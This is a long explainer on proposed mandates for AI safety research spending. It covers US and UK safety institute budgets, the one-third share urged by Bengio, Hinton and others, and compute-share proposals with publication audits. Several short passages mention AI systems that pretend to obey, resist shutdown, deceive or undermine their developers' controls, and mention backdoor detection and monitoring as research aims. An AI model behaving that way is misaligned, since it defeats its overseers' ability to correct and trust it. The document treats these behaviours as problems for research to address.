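# Government mandates for AI safety research spending and how they could be designed

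## What a research spending mandate is and how AI safety research is paid for now

A research spending mandate is a legal duty to spend a set amount of money, or a set share of a larger sum, on a particular kind of research. A mandate for AI safety would require the companies that build the most capable models, or the governments that oversee them, to devote a fixed part of their resources to making those models safe. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several versions. The best known would set aside one third of research budgets. Others would reserve part of the companies' computing power, or collect money from the companies and give it to independent researchers. Opponents would rather have governments regulate how AI systems behave and leave research budgets alone.

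The usual argument for requiring companies to fund safety research is that competition discourages them from doing so. In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that pressure to stay at the frontier may draw companies away from investing in better monitoring and control of their models. On this view, a company that spends heavily on safety loses ground to rivals that do not, and a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

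### Safety research, capability research, compute and inference

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. One example is the search for ways to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has for some time given its models the task of speeding up the training of other AI models, and progress on that task is purely capability research.

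Both kinds of research need compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run models. Training one large model can take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Running a finished model is called inference. A company's machines perform inference when a customer asks a chatbot a question, and also when the company's own engineers have a model write code.

Research and inference can overlap, because research is defined by its purpose and inference by how machines are used. The Institute for Progress describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Within five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 percent. Running the models was inference, but its purpose was safety research. A rule that reserves compute for safety therefore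 cannot treat all inference as commercial and ignore it.

### The four choices in every mandate

Anyone who drafts a mandate has to decide who must pay, how much, for what research, and who will carry the research out.

To define who must pay, legislatures could copy California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A mandate with only a compute threshold would cover a well-funded newcomer with nothing yet to sell, while a revenue threshold would exempt it.

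How much a company owes depends on the rate and the base it applies to. For a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion and a research budget of $8 billion, a 5 percent rate comes to $1 billion if the base is revenue and $400 million if it is the research budget. If the base is compute, and half of the developer's compute serves customers, including that half doubles the amount reserved at the same rate.

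The rule must then define which work counts towards the share, called qualifying research. Designing a new test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon probably counts. Running the same test on every new model is a less clear case, as is ordinary computer security. A loose definition allows relabelling, in which a company reports existing or unrelated spending as qualifying research without doing any more of it, but a strict definition may exclude useful work that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

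The company's own staff, universities and non-profit groups, or a government institute could do the research. Company researchers can study models long before release. Outsiders have less to lose from an unwelcome result, but they depend on the company for access.

Governments can support safety research through a spending floor, a levy, a reserved public budget or a tax credit, but only the first two place a duty on companies. A spending floor requires a developer to spend a minimum amount of its own money on safety research, for instance 10 percent of its research budget. A levy requires each large developer to pay, say, 1 percent of its revenue into a fund that makes research grants. A reserved public budget comes out of general taxation. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according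 to Federal Budget IQ. A tax credit reduces the tax of developers that choose to fund safety research, so one that spends $100 million might owe $20 million less.

### Government money

AI developers, governments and philanthropists now pay for safety research. It is hard for outsiders to find out how much developers spend. According to the Institute for Progress, American law requires companies to disclose very little about how they divide their compute between training, other research and serving customers. Government budgets for this research are public but small.

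The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests advanced models and develops standards for them. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years, and gave NIST another $45 million for other AI research and measurement. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. In a study of CAISI's budget, the Institute for Progress adds half of that loan to the appropriation to get a total of about $15 million a year.

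According to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 (the Institute for Progress puts the request at $27 million), while proposing to cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Congress had not settled the matter when the fiscal year began in October 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12.

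A separate bill would write CAISI into law, and the House science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorizes $20 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that some members wanted closer to the $100 million in a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, but that a House rule holds such bills to a ceiling the appropriations committee sets. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress must still appropriate the money.

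The most detailed estimate of CAISI's needs comes from the Institute for Progress, which recommends $84 million a year. Its analysts listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Department had given CAISI, then estimated the staff needed for each, at about $350,000 per technical employee including overhead. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring the field and running tests $13.7 million, working with industry and foreign governments $10.2 million, and recruiting experts into government $3.5 million. These add up to $52 million, and support staff, computing and outside contracts bring the total to $84 million. A minimal CAISI that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million, close to what the administration has requested.

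The estimate is based on a list of government tasks, and it is a poor guide to how much safety research the country needs. Contracts and grants make up 10 percent of the staff and overhead costs, or roughly $7 million of the $84 million, and computing accounts for less than $6 million. Most of the money would pay government employees to test models and write standards. Other groups have reached sums of the same order of magnitude. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up with its own secure computing facilities.

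CAISI is constrained by political interference as well as by funding. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Any mandate that sends money to a government institute has to account for that kind of interference.

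Britain spends considerably more. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to such a body. Some of the British money goes to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program under the institute, with grants of up to £200,000 per project.

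In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Spread over the four planned years, the money would raise the institute's budget by half. It was part of a package of about £600 million, mostly for defense against health and security threats from AI. According to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), the largest part of the package goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

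OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their models) for that biosecurity work. The offer is voluntary, and the credits probably cost the companies less to supply than their listed price. A mandate would need a rule for whether such credits count toward required spending, and at what value.

### Philanthropic money

Philanthropic spending is harder to total because foundations announce grants one at a time and use their own categories, and no official statistic combines them. The same funders often support policy work and journalism about AI as well as research. Coefficient Giving, for example, is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. A total for philanthropic spending on AI would therefore overstate what goes to safety research, and any narrower figure depends on how someone has classified the grants.

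Philanthropic money could also be channeled through government. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation attached to NIST, through which companies and donors could pay for fellowships and joint projects with CAISI. The Institute for Progress supports the bill but expects that CAISI would still need public appropriations for its core work.

### What existing law requires

Frontier developers already have legal safety duties that cost money to meet. These duties cover what a company discloses and how it manages risk, but the company decides how much research it does.

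SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces such risks, protects its models from theft and manages the dangers of using them internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The provision that comes closest to supporting research sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

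New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar core requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that covers the period up to June 2026, finds that these rules share four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. Lawmakers agree less about outside testing. California and New York dropped a requirement for independent evaluation before their bills became law, while Illinois kept one in its S.B. 315.

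A developer can meet the duty to assess risk with its existing methods, without inventing better ones. The duty to reduce risk could affect research more, at least where known methods fall short of what a company has promised in its framework, although the company writes that framework itself.

Federal proposals follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft Great American AI Act with the state laws and finds largely the same duties, plus licensed auditors who would examine large developers every six months. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require a published framework, confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. It had not yet passed committee in late August, when Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER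 Act*, reported one congressman's efforts to strengthen it. Neither the CSIS comparison nor the Future of Privacy Forum's describes a duty to spend a set share of anything on safety research, and as of December 2026 no American or EU law, and no pending bill, appears to contain one.

Congress has considered funding the research itself through H.R. 6088, an October 2023 bill under which the National Academy of Sciences would have set up grants for safe AI models and safe AI research. The text in AGORA's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* includes no funding amount. The Academy would have had a year to propose a budget and a number of grants, and would have been asked to identify the areas most in need of study. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

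A more recent recommendation comes closer to the idea of a share. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress, including on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend). The institute proposes no percentage, and the guidelines would not be binding.

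## A fixed share of developers' and governments' research budgets

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) contains the best-known proposal for dividing resources between safety and capability research. Released in October 2023, it called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work behind today's AI models, and both hold the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Their 22 co-authors included a third winner, Andrew Yao, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 that kept the one-third figure.

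### The research the money would pay for

The 2023 version lists five areas of research. The first, oversight and honesty, concerns how people can supervise systems whose work they struggle to judge. A model trained on human approval is rewarded as much for an answer that merely looks right as for one that is right, and a more capable model is better at producing answers that merely look right. Robustness research deals with systems that behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations or under deliberate attack. Interpretability research tries to understand a model's inner workings, so that developers need not rely on trial and error. Risk evaluation would reveal dangerous abilities earlier, since developers sometimes discover them only during training or well after release. The last area covers failures that researchers in 2023 knew mainly from theory, such as a system that pretends to obey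 or interferes with attempts to shut it down.

The *Science* version makes the agenda much broader by adding research that would help governments regulate AI or limit the damage when other protections fail, including defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats that AI makes easier. Under the 2024 list, the British government could probably count its planned £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats towards its third, although the laboratory will not make any AI model safer.

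### Why the sum should be comparable to capability spending

Bengio and colleagues describe the share they want as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. They argue that nobody would know how to make highly autonomous AI systems safe, or even how to test them properly, if developers built them today. They also expect that making systems more capable will leave some of the five problems unsolved. If they are right, a company cannot count on its ordinary research to produce the missing methods.

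"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, notes that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warns that decades could be too long for AI. Safety methods have to be ready before the systems that need them, so spending should rise while the danger still looks distant. Spending was small in 2023. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The share of publications is a poor measure of spending, but a field starting from so low a level would have to grow many times over to reach one-third.

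The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which convenes governments and funders, estimates that philanthropies spend roughly $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in advancing capabilities. That ratio excludes safety spending by developers and governments, so the true gap is smaller.

"Comparable" is a loose description of one-third. A company that spends a third of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities still spends twice as much on capabilities. The two sums would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as adapting models for particular products. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to Hemmadi (2023) in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

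### A voluntary commitment or a legal duty

The 2023 paper calls on companies and funders to allocate the one-third share voluntarily. It does not ask for a law requiring them to, although people often cite the figure in support of a mandate. It uses firmer language for other measures: regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, and should hold them liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. According to the paper, such rules would give companies a reason to invest in safety. The law would thus raise safety spending indirectly, by making unsafe products expensive, and each company would decide how much research it needed.

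A week after the paper, scientists from China and the West made the same distinction at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, had convened. The joint statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) recommends mandatory registration of powerful models and compulsory independent audits. But the signatories ask leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" to safety of one-third of their AI research and development. They also ask government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profit groups in at least the same proportion. The Chinese text is slightly more exact than the English, specifying that developers should commit a third of their research *funds* to safety *research*.

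The two proposals differ in what the money could fund and who could receive it. The paper would set aside a third for "safety and ethical use", which could include work on bias or privacy. Under the dialogue's wording, companies would have to spend their third on safety, while governments could also fund governance research. The government money would have to go to recipients outside government, so most of what a body like the UK AI Security Institute spends on its own staff would not count, but its £5 million program of outside grants would.

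A voluntary commitment would leave in place the competitive pressure that a mandate is meant to relieve. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI companies may cut corners on safety to get ahead, and compare them to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), Hinton doubted that companies would individually choose safety over profits, but he was not sure they would object "if all of them had to do it", because the burden would be equally difficult for everyone. In a later interview, described in PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, he urged the public to press governments to insist that big companies do serious safety research.

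Of the main proponents, Hinton has come closest to asking for a compulsory share, but only in interviews and without a draft rule. Some companies were already resisting regulation in 2023 because of compliance costs and legal liability, according to Insurance Journal. Russell called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies. These arguments were about regulation in general, and a company could reasonably accept audits and liability while rejecting a rule on how to divide its budget.

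The proposal is simpler for governments than for developers, because a government that wants to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety can do so in its next budget without placing a duty on anyone.

### What happened to the number in later statements

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, again calls on developers and government funders to invest at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets in safety. Its signatories now included Hinton. The spending share is still a recommendation, although the statement would make access to global markets depend on rules that stop AI systems from crossing certain lines, such as copying themselves without human approval.

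IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months later, proposes a series of global funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems. States, philanthropists and corporations would all contribute. The statement calls for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, but no longer specifies a number. The funds would build research capacity outside the companies, whereas the earlier statements asked each company to change its own budget.

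The most recent dialogues do not appear to have addressed spending shares. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists three requests from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai: that governments require safety assurance from developers, that the international community set red lines it can verify, and that researchers develop systems that are safe by design. By then the scientists regarded deception as an observed problem and emphasized that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its priorities include protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards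 on frontier models.

The scientists have not explained why they dropped the figure. They may have changed their minds, or they may have used each meeting for a new subject.

### What one-third would come to

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $10 billion a year. It spends $4 billion on large training runs, which produce the models it sells, and $6 billion on everything else, including staff, data and smaller experiments. Of that $6 billion, $500 million already goes to safety research. If the developer had to spend one-third of its whole research budget on safety research, it would owe $3.33 billion. If the rule excluded large training runs, on the ground that they are closer to manufacturing than to research, it would owe $2 billion.

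The answer also depends on where the money comes from. The developer could keep its total budget fixed and move money from other research to safety, or it could leave other research alone and add new money until safety made up a third of the larger total. In the second case, safety spending has to equal half of all other spending in the base. That is $4.75 billion if the base includes training runs (half of $9.5 billion) and $2.75 billion if it doesn't (half of $5.5 billion).

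| Base | Safety spending if the total stays fixed | Safety spending if other research stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole research budget | $3.33 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Budget without large training runs | $2.00 billion | $2.75 billion |

The highest figure is well over twice the lowest, and all four come from defensible readings of "at least one-third". Moving money within a fixed $10 billion budget would cut the developer's other research by 30 percent, slowing capability progress as well as paying for safety. Adding new money would avoid that cut. The 2023 paper refers to reorienting research, which suggests moving money, while the Beijing statement says the field will need additional funding.

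The base is just as uncertain for a government. A government might spend $3 billion a year on AI research: $1.2 billion through its military, $900 million on using AI in other fields such as medicine, and $900 million on AI itself. One-third of the total is $1 billion. Excluding military research reduces that to $600 million, and counting only research on AI itself reduces it to $300 million. Even the lowest figure is about 20 times the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing center. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million would be at least one-third of a government's AI research budget only if that entire budget were no more than £198 million.

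Besides the base, the proposal leaves open which companies it would cover. The paper refers to "major tech companies", the first dialogue to "leading AI developers" and the Beijing one to "AI developers". "AI developers" would include start-ups, and "major tech companies" could include a large company that trains no frontier models. A legislature could borrow a threshold from a law such as California's SB 53, but it would still have to decide how a diversified company like Google separates its AI research from its other research.

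None of the texts specifies an accounting period, which matters because large training runs are irregular. If the developer in the example trained a large model only every second year, a third of its whole budget would alternate between $3.33 billion and $2 billion, and it could not sensibly hire and dismiss researchers to match. The texts also do not specify whether companies must publish the research they pay for, whether they may pay outsiders to do it, who would check the accounts, or what would happen to a company that spent too little. They give no test for separating safety research from capability research, which would be needed under any definition of the base.

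These gaps are normal in a short public appeal. A call for one-third can be effective just by conveying to companies that safety deserves a main part of their effort. A statute has to produce a specific sum for each company, and writing one would mostly mean making decisions the proponents have not made.

### Where the figure comes from

No published source appears to explain why the share should be one-third. Bengio and colleagues' paper cites only one work to support the passage, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 survey of research topics by Dan Hendrycks and others. The statements from Oxford and Beijing repeat the figure without deriving it. Bengio and Hinton had earlier suggested equal spending, so one-third may be a compromise among the paper's two dozen authors, but none of them has said so.

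Hinton's own figures have varied. In June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg that companies should use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control. In April 2025 he told CBS News that the share should be "like a third" of computing power. He had also switched from a share of research budgets to a share of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses several newer proposals that make the same switch. CBS News asked the AI companies it had mentioned what share of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number.

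The one-third figure is best read as a judgment about scale. The evidence its proponents give would not easily justify one-third over a quarter or 40 percent, but their argument for a large increase does not depend on the exact number, because actual spending was far below all of these shares when they wrote. A mandate would need a better reason for its rate, since a difference of a few percentage points would cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

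Neither Bengio nor Hinton appears to have withdrawn the figure, but Bengio now puts his effort elsewhere. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he complains that the leading companies have given safety research a lower priority, and he doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time. He urges their safety researchers to leave and promotes LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. His reasons count against a spending floor that companies meet with their own staff. He argues that safety work inside a company can conflict with its main goal of making the next model easier to release, and managers with that goal would still control a larger safety budget.

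## A minimum share of computing power for published safety research

Hinton switched from proposing a share of research budgets to proposing a share of compute, which outsiders can measure more easily. A company has wide freedom in how it labels the salaries, equipment and contracts that research money pays for, whereas compute is a physical quantity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the features of AI development that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Few companies have the computing power to build advanced models, so a regulator would not have many to monitor.

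If a rule applies to all of a company's compute, nobody has to decide whether large training runs count as research, as they would under a rule based on research money. Training, experiments and serving customers all draw on the same stock of machines, which Anthropic describes as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes. The required amount also grows with the company's compute. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the amount required under a constant 5 percent share doubles too.

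A frontier developer can often raise more money for safety without cutting its other research. Buying and installing chips takes longer than raising money, so any compute the developer reserves for safety comes mostly from capability research or from serving customers. Anyone who wants to slow capability research will see this as an advantage.

Compute is a worse measure of effort, though. A project that needs ten good researchers and few chips counts for little, while a badly designed experiment on thousands of chips counts in full. Chips also differ in speed, so a rule that counted only chip-hours would let a company put its safety researchers on its oldest machines.

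The most detailed current design comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid and dangerous AI progress. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask it to slow development yet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

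The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August 2026 and covers what the United States could do alone. Its authors spent less than a week on it and call their proposals tentative. The four options are compute shares, a temporary pause, a rule that only older models may assist in AI research, and a limit on the risk each company may create. The authors think the risk limit would be the best rule if a government could run it competently.

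### How a company would divide its compute

In one example, a frontier developer must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. A company with one million identical chips would use at least 700,000 to serve customers and at least 250,000 for safety research. It would have at most 50,000 for all its work on building better models, including training, experiments and running the models that help its own engineers.

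The customer share takes compute away from research while letting companies keep earning money, but it would be a large change. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Customers therefore received at most 27 percent, and the company would have to multiply that share by more than two and a half. According to the Anthropic filing, demand has historically exceeded what the company could supply, which gives some reason to think customers would use the extra capacity. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, as might happen with machines built for training.

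A developer could also try to use the customer share for research. An outside firm might buy inference, use it to generate training data, and sell the filtered results back to the developer. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations. The authors therefore propose that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on any data they retain from serving customers.

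In the AI Futures Project's example, customers get 70 percent of the compute and safety research gets 25 percent, which is five-sixths of what remains for research. Bengio and colleagues asked for one-third of research budgets. The project's example goes so much further because its main purpose is to slow capability research, and safety research is a good use for the compute that this frees. The project notes that a high enough share for either customers or safety research would slow progress on its own. It combines the two requirements to balance safety against feasibility.

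Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. Bengio worried about safety work inside companies being controlled by managers who want to release the next model, and donations would put some of the research beyond their control. They would also avoid having to value donated model credits, since an hour on a chip is the same quantity whoever uses it. But the nonprofits would need enough staff to use what could be a very large amount of compute, and many experiments would require access to the company's unreleased models. The proposal does not specify how the nonprofits would get that access, or whether they would have to publish their work as the company does.

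The authors expect some safety research to advance capabilities too. Their projections assume that compute in the 25 percent safety share is one-fifth as useful for capabilities as compute spent on them directly, which makes it equivalent to another 5 percent of capability spending. Added to the 5 percent spent directly, this gives the company an effective capability share of 10 percent, so half of its remaining capability progress would come from spillover. The one-fifth figure is assumed rather than measured, and a higher one would make the requirement much less effective at slowing capability progress. If safety compute were half as useful for capabilities, the effective share would be 17.5 percent.

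If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, even a severe cut in compute slows research by a smaller percentage. A company that reduced the share of its compute used for capability research from 50 percent to an effective 10 percent would still work at about 45 percent of its former speed.

### Checking publication instead of purpose

Any rule that reserves resources for safety research seems to need someone who can tell which research is safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very hard. The company knows far more than the regulator about what an experiment is for, and most research will probably serve both safety and commercial purposes. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell.

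Their solution, which they credit to the researcher Evan Hubinger, is to have auditors check whether a company has published its work. The company would have to release the code and results from everything it runs on the reserved compute. It could try to do capability research there, but it would pay for all the compute and its rivals would get the findings for free. Suppose a company spends $10 million on compute to discover a better training method. Keeping the method secret may give it a lead of several months, but if it has to publish, every competitor can adopt the method at once. The company therefore has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, and outsiders would notice blatant attempts.

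Requiring publication is a clever way to avoid having to define safety research, but it deters capability research less than it seems to. The company has to use the reserved compute anyway, so by running a capability project it gives up only the safety project it could have run instead. If that safety project has no commercial value, the company may prefer the capability project even though it must publish the results. For example, a method that makes inference cheaper would still cut the company's own costs after its rivals had copied it. Publication removes only the advantage over competitors, so it works best against research whose value lies mainly in being ahead of them.

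Publication does even less to ensure that the work is good safety research. A company could fill its quota with harmless studies that nobody needs, or with very large experiments that answer small questions, though it would gain nothing over its rivals by doing so. Outside researchers could read the results and complain, and auditors could reject projects that plainly have nothing to do with safety. In less obvious cases, the rule depends on the company's own staff wanting to do useful work.

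By default, the company would publish the results of every job it runs on the reserved compute, along with all the code except for categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Auditors would confirm that this material had been published and decide case by case when a safety researcher appealed to withhold more. They would have full access to the records of what ran, and instructions to make sure that any capability progress became public. They would therefore have to judge what counts as capability progress, but only for material that someone wants to keep secret.

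On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, described the trouble redactions caused for METR's report on risks at AI companies. The companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence, and new considerations emerged once the group could talk to more people. The AI Futures Project's design would be better in one respect, because independent auditors would decide on the exceptions. But if they granted many, outsiders would again struggle to judge the research.

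The authors also describe a version without compulsory publication, which they consider competitive with their own. Auditors would confirm that the company was using the compute for safety research and estimate how much it could gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would then adjust the required share according to the size of this spillover. This version would let researchers work with secret code, but it would require the judgments that publication was meant to avoid. The authors do not explain whether a larger spillover would raise or lower the share. Lowering it would limit the capability progress, but would also reward a company for choosing safety projects that improve its products.

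### Starting at 5 percent

Because the publication rule might fail, the proposal starts with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. The government would then adjust the details, such as which code companies may withhold, until the reserved compute seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. It would raise the share to something like 25 percent only after that.

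Someone would have to decide when that point had come, and the proposal contains no test for it. The proposal does call for the government to learn to measure capabilities well, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Private tests would make the score harder to manipulate. If capabilities rose faster than expected, the government could tighten the shares. There is no comparable index of safety progress, so officials could tell more easily whether the rule was failing to slow capabilities than whether it was producing useful safety research.

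The authors recommend that government and companies start with pilots in which companies reserve between 5 and 20 percent of their compute for safety. They expect this measure to do the most immediate good of those they would like to test. It also has the most practical details to settle, because nobody yet knows how much publication is workable for researchers. The authors would rather test the full rule, although governments could try out only the checks on compute use, without enforcing any share. They also suggest negotiating auditors' access and vetting the auditors in advance, so that these steps would not delay a stricter regime.

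The full 70 and 25 percent shares could come later. In the authors' projections, they begin when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone the authors call Automated Coder. In August, their median estimates for when this would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. The authors disagreed about whether an aggressive slowdown would already be worthwhile, but all supported immediate pilots of a moderate one.

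### The authors' reservations

The authors worry most that publication could make the safety research less relevant. A company will not want to run safety experiments with its latest production code if the experiments would reveal that code to competitors. Its researchers might study older or simplified systems instead, and miss problems that occur only in the newest ones. Requiring a company to publish more reduces what it gains from secret capability research, but also gives it a stronger reason to keep its most important systems out of the safety work. The exceptions for sensitive code are an attempt at a compromise, and the authors are unsure what the best compromise would be.

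Their other reservation is that any rule setting a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still relatively low. Suppose that at full speed an early stage of AI development takes ten months and a much later stage takes one month, because AI has by then made research far faster. A rule that halves the pace of research adds ten months to the early stage and only one to the late stage. They would prefer to add more time to the late stage, because they expect it to be the most dangerous and also the time when AI systems can contribute most to safety research.

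A government could reduce this problem by raising the required shares as capabilities grow, which the plan allows. But it would have to act fast, because the stages where a tighter rule matters most might last only weeks.

Publication also has a drawback for a country that acts alone, because Chinese companies could read the results as easily as American ones. *AI 2040* recommends publishing nearly all AI research under an agreement with China, but only safety research under a purely American rule. It adds that the loss from publishing would be smaller if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway.

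### Criticism from outside

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on the July letter and the proposals that followed it, Zvi Mowshowitz found a minimum share for safety appealing but saw "obvious problems pinning down what that means". He was more interested in requiring companies to show that their systems are safe. His objection applies most directly to the version in which auditors classify research. Publication reduces the need for a precise definition but, as the problem of harmless and useless studies shows, does not eliminate it.

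The most detailed criticism was of the legal claim that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog answered that no existing statute mentions how companies allocate compute. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, is meant to increase production, and courts might not let a president use it to make data centers do less. The reader estimated that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years, by which time the Automated Coder milestone might already have passed.

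Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. Moving that fast depends on a crisis and a ready text. The critic advised drafting a bill before anything else, and a third reader agreed, so that Congress could act on it after the next serious incident. The legal objection is a strong reason to doubt that a government could impose compute shares at once, but a much weaker argument against the shares themselves, since every spending floor discussed so far would need a new law.

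One proposed model for the access auditors would need is METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems. A reader objected that this access is voluntary, and that a company could withdraw it as soon as an audit threatened to restrict its training. Others compared AI companies with banks, whose examiners have a legal right to enter. A mandate could include such a right, but a voluntary pilot could not, so its results might make auditing look easier than it would be at an unwilling company.

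Some readers feared that slowing American companies would give the lead to China. The authors reply that the United States has some time to spare. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. This argument supports the customer share better than it supports publication, which would give Chinese developers new material to copy.

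Other readers did not trust any government with so much power over AI. Compute shares compare well with most alternatives on this point, because the same percentages apply to every company. An official would find it harder to punish a disfavored developer with a fixed share than with a subjective estimate of the developer's risk, and a company that bribed officials to ignore a violation would leave clearer evidence.

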